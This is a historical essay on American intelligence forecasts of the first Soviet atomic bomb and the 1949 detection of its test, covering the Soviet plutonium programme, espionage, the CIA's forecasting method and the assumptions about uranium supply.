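# US forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb and the detection of its first test in 1949

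## The American atomic monopoly and how a plutonium bomb is made

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until August 1949. For most of that time, American intelligence analysts tried to forecast when the Soviet Union would build one. A CIA report circulated on 24 August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, as Steury recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Five days later, on 29 August, Soviet scientists exploded a plutonium bomb called RDS-1 on a range near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans, who called the test Joe-1, learned of it within weeks because US Air Force weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion on filter papers. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

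### Why the date mattered, and who was responsible for it

After the war, the United States adopted a policy of containment, which meant holding back Soviet expansion without going to war. Colonel Raymond Franck, in his foreword to Shamberg (2001), *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, writes that the original idea was perhaps 15 years of watchful restraint, with the Soviets about a decade away from a usable bomb. The CIA forecast a shorter wait, as its estimates from 1946 onwards pointed to the early 1950s. Either way, the United States expected to be the only nuclear power for years while it rebuilt Western Europe, and so to have the advantage if a crisis turned into a war.

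The United States had few atomic bombs early in its monopoly. Shamberg cites figures of 9 in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Military planners therefore used the forecasts to judge how long they had before both sides would be armed. Stalin also seems to have connected the forecasts with American strategy. The director of the Soviet uranium mines in Central Asia recalled Stalin telling him that the Americans expected no Soviet bomb for 10 to 15 years and had based their strategy on that expectation.

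The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for the national judgement of when the Soviets would have a bomb. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, whose members came from the State Department, Army, Navy, Air Force, Atomic Energy Commission and CIA, wrote the 1949 estimates. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission was in charge of America's own bombs. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw atomic matters, and its chairman had asked for the twice-yearly estimates.

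A separate, secret Air Force office, AFOAT-1, ran the detection programme, which the Air Force called Long Range Detection. The Air Force's weather service flew the programme's aircraft, and Tracerlab, a private laboratory, did most of the chemical analysis of the dust. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos analysed a sample independently, and the Naval Research Laboratory looked for the same debris in rainwater, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents.

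### From uranium to plutonium

Every uranium atom has 92 protons in its nucleus, but the number of neutrons varies. These variants are called isotopes, and physicists label each by its mass number, the total of its protons and neutrons. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, is about 140 times rarer. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, or undergo fission, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

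The fragments, called fission products, rarely have equal masses, as Smyth explained in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account of the wartime project. The most common have mass numbers of 90 to 100 and of 134 to 144. Most fission products are radioactive. Their half-lives, the time it takes half of an isotope's atoms to decay, range from fractions of a second to a year or more.

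A bomb can use uranium-235 directly, but this requires separating two isotopes that are chemically almost identical. The Soviets built a plant with thousands of machines in sequence to do this, but in 1948 it could enrich uranium to only 75 per cent, and the bomb needed 94 per cent. They did not test a bomb that used uranium-235 until 1951.

Plutonium avoided this difficulty. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 with a half-life of 23 minutes. Neptunium-239 then decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.3 days. Slow neutrons split plutonium-239 as they split uranium-235, and because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemical methods can separate them.

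The neutrons come from a reactor, or "pile" in the language of the 1940s. Fission releases neutrons at high speed, and slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. Engineers therefore surround the fuel with a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, which is water containing a heavier isotope of hydrogen. Smyth gave the condition for a chain reaction as a product of four factors:

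k = ε × p × f × η

A reactor's chain reaction can be followed from one batch of fast neutrons to the next. The factor ε, slightly above 1, accounts for the extra neutrons produced when some of the batch cause fission before slowing down. The probability that a neutron slows down without uranium-238 capturing it is p. The probability that a slow neutron ends up in uranium rather than in the moderator, the coolant or an impurity is f, and η is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron the uranium absorbs. Multiplying the four factors gives k, the size of the next generation of neutrons relative to the last. For the reaction to sustain itself, k must be slightly more than 1, because some neutrons leak out.

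The captures that make plutonium also remove neutrons from the chain reaction. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons so readily that the designers' main effort went into keeping the reaction going. Every impurity lowers f, so a country building a reactor has to obtain large amounts of a few materials at a purity that hardly anyone else needs, which is one of the signs an outsider can look for.

### The production chain and its outward signs

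To make plutonium, the Soviets had to build something like the American works at Hanford, in Washington State. In the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the US government and the DuPont company agreed on a uranium fuel factory, three reactors and two huge chemical plants.

Making a plutonium bomb begins with uranium ore, and each ton of uranium took thousands of tons of it. The Soviet combine in Central Asia processed 176,600 tons of ore in 1947 and employed more than 18,000 people by the beginning of 1950. Mining on this scale is hard to hide from people who live nearby, and the Soviets also drew on mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Western intelligence had sources. Mills turn the ore into a concentrate of uranium oxide (U3O8), which is about 85 per cent uranium by weight. Analysts usually counted supplies in this form. At this stage of production, an outsider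 might see freight trains or their paperwork.

A factory then converts the oxide into metal pure enough for a reactor. Soviet chemists produced their first kilogram of this metal in late 1944, and their first reactor needed roughly 50 tons. The conversion uses up a reactive metal. The Soviets used very pure calcium, and the Americans used magnesium. Anyone who learns that a uranium works is receiving such a metal by the ton can infer something about how much uranium it plans to make.

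Analysts can look for a reactor by tracking the supply of its moderator or the heat it gives off. American analysts tracked the moderator, and in July 1949 R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department summarised their evidence. They had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. They had "not even low grade rumors" of reactor-grade graphite, though Arneson added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, he noted, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The heavy-water programme was real, but it was the wrong basis for dating the bomb, whose plutonium came from a graphite reactor. The Moscow Electrode Plant had begun producing graphite for the first Soviet reactor by about August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA did not know that the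 Soviets had chosen graphite.

The heat worried the Soviets more. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran it, to move the planned plutonium works to a lakeshore in the Urals. Bukharin quotes Kurchatov's letter in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. At the original site the works would have needed cooling towers, with water at about 80°C, and the steam would have revealed them, especially in winter. A lake could absorb the heat without towers. Others had objected that reconnaissance aircraft could use the lake as a landmark, but Kurchatov answered that the district had many lakes of similar shape.

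Irradiated uranium goes next to a chemical separation plant. Workers dissolve it in acid and add a carrier, a compound that brings the plutonium down with it as a solid and leaves many of the fission products in solution. They dissolve that solid, change the plutonium's chemical state so that it stays in solution, and precipitate the carrier again to remove the fission products that had come along. They repeat the cycle until the plutonium is clean enough. By Shamberg's figures, only about 0.01 per cent of the Soviet uranium came out as plutonium, or 100 grams from each ton, and each ton required 11.6 tons of nitric acid and some 2,000 tons of cooling water. A bomb took about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and therefore 50 tons of uranium and nearly 600 tons of acid.

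This is also the dirtiest part of the process. According to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993), the Soviet plant discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River from its start-up in December 1948. It also captured none of its krypton-85, a radioactive gas among the fission products, and released all of it through the stack. Wind can carry such gas to places where foreign observers can sample it without reaching the plant. American forces had already tried environmental sampling in wartime Europe to locate possible German atomic sites, as Oleynikov notes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000). When radioactive air turned up over the North Pacific in September 1949, Atomic Archive's *Report of Surveilance*, a CIA memorandum, listed gases from Hanford and waste from a Russian bomb plant among the possible causes.

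The Americans had some evidence of the separation plant before the test. Arneson reported that the Soviets appeared to have completed a chemical works with "the earmarks" of plutonium extraction. He cautioned that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. If this was the plant in the Urals, it had been running for about half a year.

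Building the weapon itself produces the fewest visible signs. Metallurgists shape the plutonium into two hemispheres, and designers surround it with explosives that compress it until a runaway chain reaction starts. The Soviet design bureau did this work at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, on the grounds of a former munitions plant, where experiments with explosives would not have seemed unusual.

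An observer has to get close to detect nearly all of these signs, and Soviet security made that very difficult. The government put the main sites in closed cities that appeared on no map. Documents referred to uranium as lead, tar, phosphorus or bismuth. The first foreign aircraft to pass over the Urals plutonium works was Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane, more than a decade after the reactor started. But a test in the open air sends light, sound, ground tremors and radioactive debris in all directions, and site security cannot contain them.

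### The Soviet timeline

Historians can now date most of the Soviet programme from Russian publications of the 1990s. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet academic system, based his account on them. Stalin's government set up an atomic project in February 1943 but gave it few resources. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. The all-out programme began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria with power over every ministry.

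Kurchatov started the first research reactor, F-1, in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It held 45 tons of uranium, much of it seized in Germany, and about 400 tons of graphite. The production reactor in the Urals reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. It broke down repeatedly, and the engineers shut it for major repairs from January to late March 1949. The separation plant delivered its first product in February, and in April the metallurgists sent Kurchatov an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium. They had the hemispheres for the bomb ready at the beginning of August. The government had planned for the bomb to be ready on 1 March, but it exploded at seven in the morning on 29 August. Beria and Kurchatov reported its force to Stalin as at least 10,000 tons of TNT.

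The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first reactor, F-1, to their first explosion. The Americans had taken about 31, from December 1942 to July 1945. An analyst who knew when F-1 had started and assumed the American pace would have come within weeks of the right date, but Stalin ordered complete secrecy about the reactor.

### What espionage supplied

Soviet agents had been collecting material on the American and British projects since 1941. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 reports from the United States, including 29 on uranium-graphite reactors and 55 on the chemistry of uranium, some with data on producing the pure metal. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the British project and then worked at Los Alamos. In the second half of 1945 the Soviets received through him a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans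 had tested that July. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of RDS-1, acknowledged in 1992 that RDS-1 was a replica of the American bomb.

The help had limits. Kurchatov feared that the material might have been planted to mislead them, so his scientists spent much effort checking it by experiment and calculation. By Shamberg's account, it did not tell them how to detonate the charge. They also needed uranium and a reactor, which a drawing could not supply. Shamberg reports that using the American design saved about a year, while Burr estimates that espionage as a whole saved a year or two. American analysts did not allow for any such gain, but even two years would account for only about half the gap between August 1949 and mid-1953.

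## The forecasts of a Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

Americans began to forecast a Soviet bomb before they had tested their own. On 21 May 1945 General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bombs, telephoned a DuPont executive to ask how long the Soviets would need to build a plant like Hanford. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a study of American atomic intelligence, describes the call. The executive thought the Soviets would never manage to build one. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and he recalled that the local mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death".

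On 1 June 1945, executives of four firms that had built or equipped the Manhattan Project's plants gave their estimates to the Interim Committee, which was planning post-war atomic policy. Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought the Soviets would need four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. DuPont had built Hanford in 27 months. For the plants that separated uranium isotopes, estimates ranged from three years, if the Soviets had German help or American secrets, to ten years. These estimates covered building the plants but not making a bomb, and Groves grew more confident that the Soviets would need over a decade to get one.

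Ten days later a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a much shorter estimate. Its members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They argued that Soviet scientists had known the basic facts of nuclear power since 1940 and would need three or four years at most, but in October Szilard told Congress that it might take six years.

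Groves changed his estimate too, giving three ranges within about two months. At a War Department meeting in September 1945, he said the Soviets would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power starting with "no particular ideas" would take 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. The ranges assumed different conditions, so they do not necessarily contradict one another, but a listener who remembered only the numbers would have thought the danger was receding. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, President Truman went further than Groves and thought the Soviets would never match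 the American achievement.

Many of the individual forecasts in the table below come from *How Long Until Armageddon?*, in which the historian Michael Gordin collected them from testimony, letters and the press. The forecasts by the Franck committee, Irving Langmuir and Harrison Brown, and the one in Groves's 1948 article, come from Houghton. The official and British forecasts come from Steury and from the estimates themselves. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the table counts from the day of the forecast. A dash means that these historians record no particular grounds for the forecast.

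| Forecaster | Date made | Date predicted | Stated grounds | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | 11 June 1945 | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | Able Soviet scientists who already knew the basic facts | 2 to 14 months early |
| Groves, to the War Department | 28 Sept 1945 | 1952 to 1955 | Peacetime effort; industry the harder part | 3 to 6 years late |
| Groves, to the House | 9 Oct 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | Depends on how "all-out" the effort is | 1 to 16 years late |
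| Leo Szilard, physicist | 18 Oct 1945 | Late 1951 | Ability of Soviet physicists | 2 years late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Nov 1945 | Late 1948 | Quality of Soviet science | 9 months early |
| Groves, to the Senate | 29 Nov 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | Complete secrecy; weak Soviet industry | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 10 Dec 1945 | Late 1947 | – | 20 months early |
| Harrison Brown, chemist | Early 1946 | Early 1949 | Quality of Soviet science | About 6 months early |
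| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | Incentive, talent, technology, starting point, uranium | About 2 years late |
| Senator Vandenberg | 18 April 1946 | By April 1951 | – | Correct as a limit, which was 20 months late |
| ORE 3/1 | 31 Oct 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Soviet and German capabilities, American experience | 4 months to 4 years late |
| ORE | 1 June 1947 | Not before January 1950 | One small reactor at most, then the American pace | Limit 4 months late |
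| CIA | 15 Dec 1947 | Not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | American, British and Canadian experience | 16 months; over 3 years late |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | 14 April 1948 | Not for "a long time to come" | – | No date to test |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1 May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | – | About 3 to 20 years late |
| Groves, in a magazine | June 1948 | 1955 or later | Scale of the industrial effort | At least 6 years late |
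| CIA | 6 July 1948 | Earliest mid-1950; most probable mid-1953 | American, British and Canadian experience | 10 months; 46 months late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | 23 July 1948 | January 1951 | Limited uranium | 16 months late |
| William Laurence, journalist | 6 Nov 1948 | Late 1952 | – | 3 years late |
| Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | 1 July 1949 | Earliest mid-1950; most probable mid-1953 | Heavy-water programme, possible plutonium plant | 10 months; 46 months late |
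| CIA | 24 Aug 1949 | The same | The same committee's estimate | The same |
| CIA | 20 Sept 1949 | The same | The same committee's estimate | The same, three weeks after the test |

Gordin writes that even the lower guesses overestimated how long the Soviets would take. Most did, but the Franck committee, Langmuir, Brown and Vandenberg, in his first guess, all predicted too early a date. That does not prove they had a better method, since the guesses ranged from two years to twenty and some were likely to be close. Oppenheimer conceded that his own "was a bad guess" when lawyers read his letter back to him at his 1954 security hearing.

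### The official estimates

ORE first estimated when the Soviets would have a bomb in one paragraph of ORE 3/1, a short survey of Soviet weapons programmes. The analysts thought the Soviets would probably bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, and could have a stockpile by 1956. They had very little evidence, and warned that any estimate of Soviet capabilities ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

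In June 1947 the analysts set January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. By the end of the year they were more relaxed, and so, it seems, was much of official Washington. On 6 November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Three days later Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, wrote that the Soviets probably had no bomb and would need years to build one. He attributed this to "Responsible Government authorities", whose reassessment had removed some of the urgency of 1945. On 15 December the CIA told Congress that it could not estimate a probable date, but that the Soviets were unlikely to have a bomb before 1953 and almost certainly would not have one before 1951.

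Less than seven months after analysts declined to give a probable date for the first Soviet bomb, the CIA gave one. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, put the most probable date at mid-1953. He gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". He wrote that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, although the earliest date had moved forward from 1951. Hillenkoetter also admitted that the CIA still could not determine the project's exact status. One new report suggested delay, saying that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947.

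The dates then did not change for fourteen months. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee kept both in its estimate of 1 July 1949, even though it had taken the suspected plutonium plant into account in setting the earliest date. In his State Department covering note, Arneson described that estimate as the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses.

On 20 September 1949, analysts in the CIA's ORE repeated their forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb in Intelligence Memorandum 225, later published in a collection of Truman-era documents (CIA, 1994). An Air Force aircraft had picked up debris from the test seventeen days earlier. On 9 September, eleven days before the memorandum, CIA director Hillenkoetter had given Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis,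 according to Burr's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*.

Steury concludes that further analysis made the projections as a whole "more precise but less accurate". This holds for the central forecast, which ORE first gave as a four-year range and finally as a single date in the last year of that range. The error in the earliest date given for a bomb grew and then partly shrank. That date was 4 months after the actual test in the 1946 and June 1947 estimates, 16 months after it in December 1947, and 10 months after it from July 1948, so no estimate in the official series allowed for a bomb in 1949. The December 1947 estimate was also less precise than ORE 3/1, because it had no upper limit.

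### Two dates instead of one

From July 1948 every official estimate gave an "earliest possible" date and a "most probable" one. The analysts attached no probabilities to either, so readers could not tell how likely they considered a year in between, such as 1951. The gap between the dates mattered to war planners. The 1948 memorandum estimated that the Soviets would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, the most probable date, but up to 50 if it came in 1950, the earliest possible.

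Arneson noted that military planners put "a premium on being safe" and so assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, which pointed to the mid-1950 date. Someone deciding how urgently to spend money on detection or air defence could just as easily be reassured by the mid-1953 date.

Giving two dates also obscured the size of the mistake. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR*, dated 25 October 1949, compared the test with mid-1950 and did not mention mid-1953. Hillenkoetter gave Congress a similar account that month. Burr writes that the bomb came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected, a range that covers both dates. Mid-1953 is the fairer measure of what the analysts expected, because they had called it the most probable date and mid-1950 only remotely possible. By that measure, their forecast was almost four years too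 late.

### Adding the American schedule to a Soviet starting point

In ORE 3/1 the analysts listed what they had to work with: Soviet scientific and industrial capabilities, the past performance of Soviet scientists and of Germans under Soviet control, and American experience. According to Steury, the American experience provided the framework, and analysts fitted scraps of evidence about the Soviets into it. They matched the Soviets to a point on the American schedule and added the time the Americans had taken from there. The reasoning comes down to a sum:

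B = R + (31 months × s)

Here R is the date of the first Soviet reactor and B is the date of the first Soviet bomb. The 31 months are the American interval from first reactor to first test. The factor s is the Soviet interval divided by the American one, so s is 2 if the Soviets took twice as long.

The estimate of 1 June 1947 is the clearest example of the method. The analysts believed the Soviets had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed the Soviets would match the American pace "from this date" and so need 31 months to build a bomb. That made January 1950 the earliest date in their estimate.

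The weak point was R. F-1 had been running since December 1946, so the analysts had started the clock five months late. At the American pace, every month of error in the start date moves the answer by a month:

| Assumed start of the first Soviet reactor | First bomb at the American pace | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 1946 (the true date) | Late July 1949 | 1 month early |
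| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | 4 months late |
| December 1947 | July 1950 | 10 months late |
| December 1950 | July 1953 | 46 months late |

The July 1948 memorandum does not show how its two dates were calculated, but they can be compared with the American schedule. On that schedule, a reactor started in about December 1947 would lead to a bomb in mid-1950. A bomb in mid-1953, the most probable date, would require a reactor started at the end of 1950. The analysts cannot have believed that, because in Memorandum 225 they supposed that the Soviets had already been running at least one small reactor, probably a graphite one, for a year or more. The mid-1953 date must therefore have rested on a slower pace than the American one. If the first reactor started in late 1947, the Soviets would have taken about 2.2 times as long as the Americans (s ≈ 2.2).

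The most probable date was 46 months too late. On this reconstruction, the wrong start date explains only about 10 of those months. The other 36 came from assuming that the Soviets would take more than twice as long as the Americans, when they kept almost the same pace. If the analysts had known about F-1, they would have corrected the earliest date, but their most probable date would still have been about three years late unless they had also revised their views of Soviet industry and uranium.

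The choice of milestone also affected the forecast. Gordin puts the whole American effort at three and a half years. Memorandum 225 dated the start of the Soviet programme to late 1945, and adding three and a half years gives about mid-1949, very close to the actual date. But the agreement would have been luck. After the test the CIA moved the start back to 1943, and *Time*'s Science pages later reported a RAND Corporation study that put the beginning of Soviet atomic work at about the same time as the American. Counting from 1943 gives a bomb in 1946 or 1947. The method could produce any year from 1946 to 1953 depending on the starting point, so it needed very good evidence about that point, and ORE had almost none.

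In September 1945, Houghton reports, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum against using the American record as a guide to how soon another country could build a bomb. The United States had needed six and a half years from the discovery of fission to the bomb, but for part of that time nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Any later country would know that one would, and could skip much of the laboratory work. Steury adds other advantages that the analysts left out, including published American information and espionage.

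These arguments all point to an s below 1, which the Soviets did not achieve either. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet shortcuts and handicaps seem to have roughly cancelled out, at least from the first reactor onwards. The analysts had counted the handicaps in full but given almost no weight to the shortcuts.

The analysts used the schedule better after the Soviet test. In their October 1949 revision, they reasoned back from the explosion and concluded that the Soviets must have had a production reactor running since about October 1948. According to the Nuclear Museum, the reactor was working satisfactorily in the autumn of that year.

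### What counted as having the bomb

Another difficulty was that most forecasters did not specify which milestone they meant, which Gordin calls the problem of specification. A forecast of "five years" might refer to the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a production process, a first test, a stockpile or an aircraft able to reach the United States. People who gave the same number could therefore be predicting quite different things.

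This changes how several forecasts in the table should be read. In December 1945 Vandenberg expected the Soviets to "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years. That was 20 months too early if he meant a bomb, and already out of date if he meant the knowledge, because Fuchs had passed them information. Carpenter's forecast of four or five years covered only a plutonium works. The Soviets took about three and a half years from Stalin's decree to the first product of their separation plant, so his figure was somewhat too long.

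The ambiguity matters most in ORE 3/1, which forecast that the Soviets would bring a bomb to the stage of production between 1950 and 1953. If that meant production in quantity, the forecast was reasonable. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953. The later estimates cannot be defended in this way. The July 1948 memorandum estimates when the Soviets would have completed their first bomb, and a CIA memorandum to the Secretary of Defense that September, which Gordin quotes, gives the same two dates for the explosion of one. Between 1946 and 1948, then, the analysts defined the event more narrowly and moved it later, even though a first bomb should come before production in quantity.

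Vague wording also let the date drift. In Gordin's account, people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the present. None of the individuals he quotes gave five years on two occasions, but the official estimates fit his account well up to July 1948. The middle of the ORE 3/1 range was the start of 1952, a little over five years after the analysts wrote it. The July 1948 forecast was mid-1953, five years away. In the twenty months between the two estimates, the forecast date had moved eighteen months later. After that the analysts kept to mid-1953, and the remaining wait fell to less than four years.

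The reasoning of June 1947 shows how a forecast can drift later even when its wording is careful. The analysts had no report of a large Soviet reactor, so they applied the American timetable from the day they wrote. If Soviet secrecy had kept such news from them, repeating this method each month would have moved the predicted date back by a month each time, whatever progress the Soviets had made.

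### Secrets, interests and late guesses

Gordin also argues that institutions favoured dates that suited them. He says the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which had reason to fear that atomic weapons would make it obsolete, favoured a later one. He gives no dated forecast from either service, and the official papers do not show the split. Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence concurred in the July 1948 estimate, and all three sat on the committee that repeated it a year later. According to Burr, Air Force intelligence issued a paper with the same conclusion on 13 July 1949. The services may well have argued for different dates in private before agreeing on a common text, but the agreed estimates can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

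He also claims that people with more access to secret information tended to forecast later dates. Groves knew more than anyone about the American project and gave the latest dates. Compton and Oppenheimer, also well informed, were nearly as dismissive in 1948. But the people who gave the earliest dates, the Franck committee, Brown and Bethe, had all worked on the Manhattan Project. In 1948 Laurence, a journalist, forecast the same year that Compton gave as his earliest date. The CIA had secret reports on the Soviet programme that none of these men could see, yet its most probable date was later than Laurence's.

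Political views complicate the comparison further. Many scientists who predicted an early Soviet bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, and the prospect of soon losing the US monopoly strengthened their case. Later dates supported the opposite policy. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues of a later book by Houghton, Nancy Gallagher raises the possibility that Groves and others manufactured the consensus on slow Soviet progress because it helped their case for competing with the Soviets. Groves's talks with the industrialists count somewhat against this, because he was collecting pessimistic estimates of Soviet industry in private in May and June 1945, before the public argument over international control had begun.

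Groves's forecasts seem to have differed from the physicists' because he knew different things. The physicists knew how the bomb worked and had met the Soviet scientists who would have to copy it, and neither seemed a reason to expect a long delay. Groves knew how many factories the work had taken. He also knew, as hardly any of the physicists did, that the United States and Britain had secretly gained control of nearly all the world's known uranium.

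## How uranium supply was turned into a limit on Soviet bombs

Groves knew about the uranium supply because he chaired the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain had set up in 1944 to buy uranium and thorium ore around the world and keep it from other countries. (A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, which also fissions.) To learn how much ore there was, he ran a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). The Manhattan Project hid the cost from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. The Trust obtained exclusive rights to the Shinkolobwe mine's output in the Belgian Congo, and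 the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their own supplies from the Soviet Union.

This seemed to give American analysts a simple way to judge the Soviet programme. If the West knew where the world's uranium was and controlled nearly all of it, the analysts could estimate how much was left for the Soviets and how many bombs it would make.

### Why uranium looked measurable

ORE's nuclear analysts had first hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and by March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts turned to what they could estimate from a distance, such as industrial capacity and raw materials. Steury calls uranium the obvious place to start. Nobody could make a bomb without it, and prewar geological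 surveys were still available in foreign libraries.

The method also suited the people using it. Henry Lowenhaupt had worked in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, which moved into the new central intelligence agency in 1947. He recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the army engineers who ran the section were used to working out the minimum time a job would take and then judging the likely delays. They thought in "man days, truckloads, cubic yards", and the section's scientists learned to look for the bottlenecks on which such calculations depended.

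Once the analysts had decided that uranium was the bottleneck, they gave other evidence less weight. Steury writes that they judged the lack of rich ore to cancel out anything the Soviets had gained from German scientists or from spying. Better designs do not produce more uranium, so this reasoning is sound if ore is the constraint, but if something else is, analysts who follow it will ignore the evidence that matters.

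Soviet uranium prospects did look poor before the war. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the country's search for radioactive minerals to a single mine at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Miners took 5,000 tons of ore from it between 1923 and 1936, when they hit groundwater and the mine closed. In 1927 geologists traced a radioactive rock in a museum collection to another deposit, at Taboshar in Tajikistan, but the ore there was also poor. At the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium to work with. A large-scale search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new.

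These results partly reflected how little anyone had looked for uranium. Before the war, people mined uranium ore mainly for its radium, and Tiuia-Muiun yielded only about a gram of radium from every 250 to 300 tons. The Soviet state had suppressed private prospecting, so scientists had to search for deposits as well as do their research. When they drew up new plans in 1940, they kept to Central Asia, where they already knew of some ore. The known deposits were therefore a minimum, but the analysts treated them as close to the total. Steury attributes the analysts' confidence to how solid this data seemed, and rejects the suggestion by Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, that Soviet deception caused it.

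The scarcity of uranium proved temporary elsewhere too. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, dates the great powers' rush for uranium from 1943 to about 1950 and links it to the belief that the metal was rare. According to *Time*, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy eventually reported that plenty of ore was in sight and thought the military could have as many bombs as it considered necessary, given several years' notice.

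### What the Trust's 97 per cent meant

Accounts of the Trust often say that it controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium. The figure comes from a letter to the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, and it is narrower than that. In the letter, Groves (1945) claimed 97 per cent of the current output of the countries then producing uranium. He gave quite different shares for ore that nobody was yet mining:

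| Uranium | Trust countries' share | Held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits fit for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits workable in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

The Soviets may well have been better placed than the Americans in the last of these categories. Groves thought they could use such ore only if they completely disregarded production costs. The Combined Policy Committee, made up of American, British and Canadian officials who supervised the Trust, discussed his letter and recorded that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would need "a revolution in extraction technique". Groves told the committee he had no evidence of high-grade Soviet deposits. The committee reaffirmed the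 Trust's policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium wherever it might be.

Groves described his figures as rough approximations that showed only the general order of magnitude, and he ruled out ever controlling the whole world supply. He assumed that the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project was 100 tons of uranium and thorium, but the Soviets had already taken about three times that weight of uranium compounds out of Germany.

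### Export controls

Western governments also tried to keep the Soviets from getting equipment to process the ore they had. In April 1946 the United States put vacuum pumps on its export control list, which stopped a recent order by Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York. In mid-1947 the American command in Europe halted shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany, where a plant at Bitterfeld needed both to purify calcium for making uranium metal. These early restrictions must have been American, because Western countries did not set up COCOM, the committee that coordinated their export controls, until 1949–50. Lowenhaupt and Steury nevertheless both connect the 1946 restrictions with COCOM.

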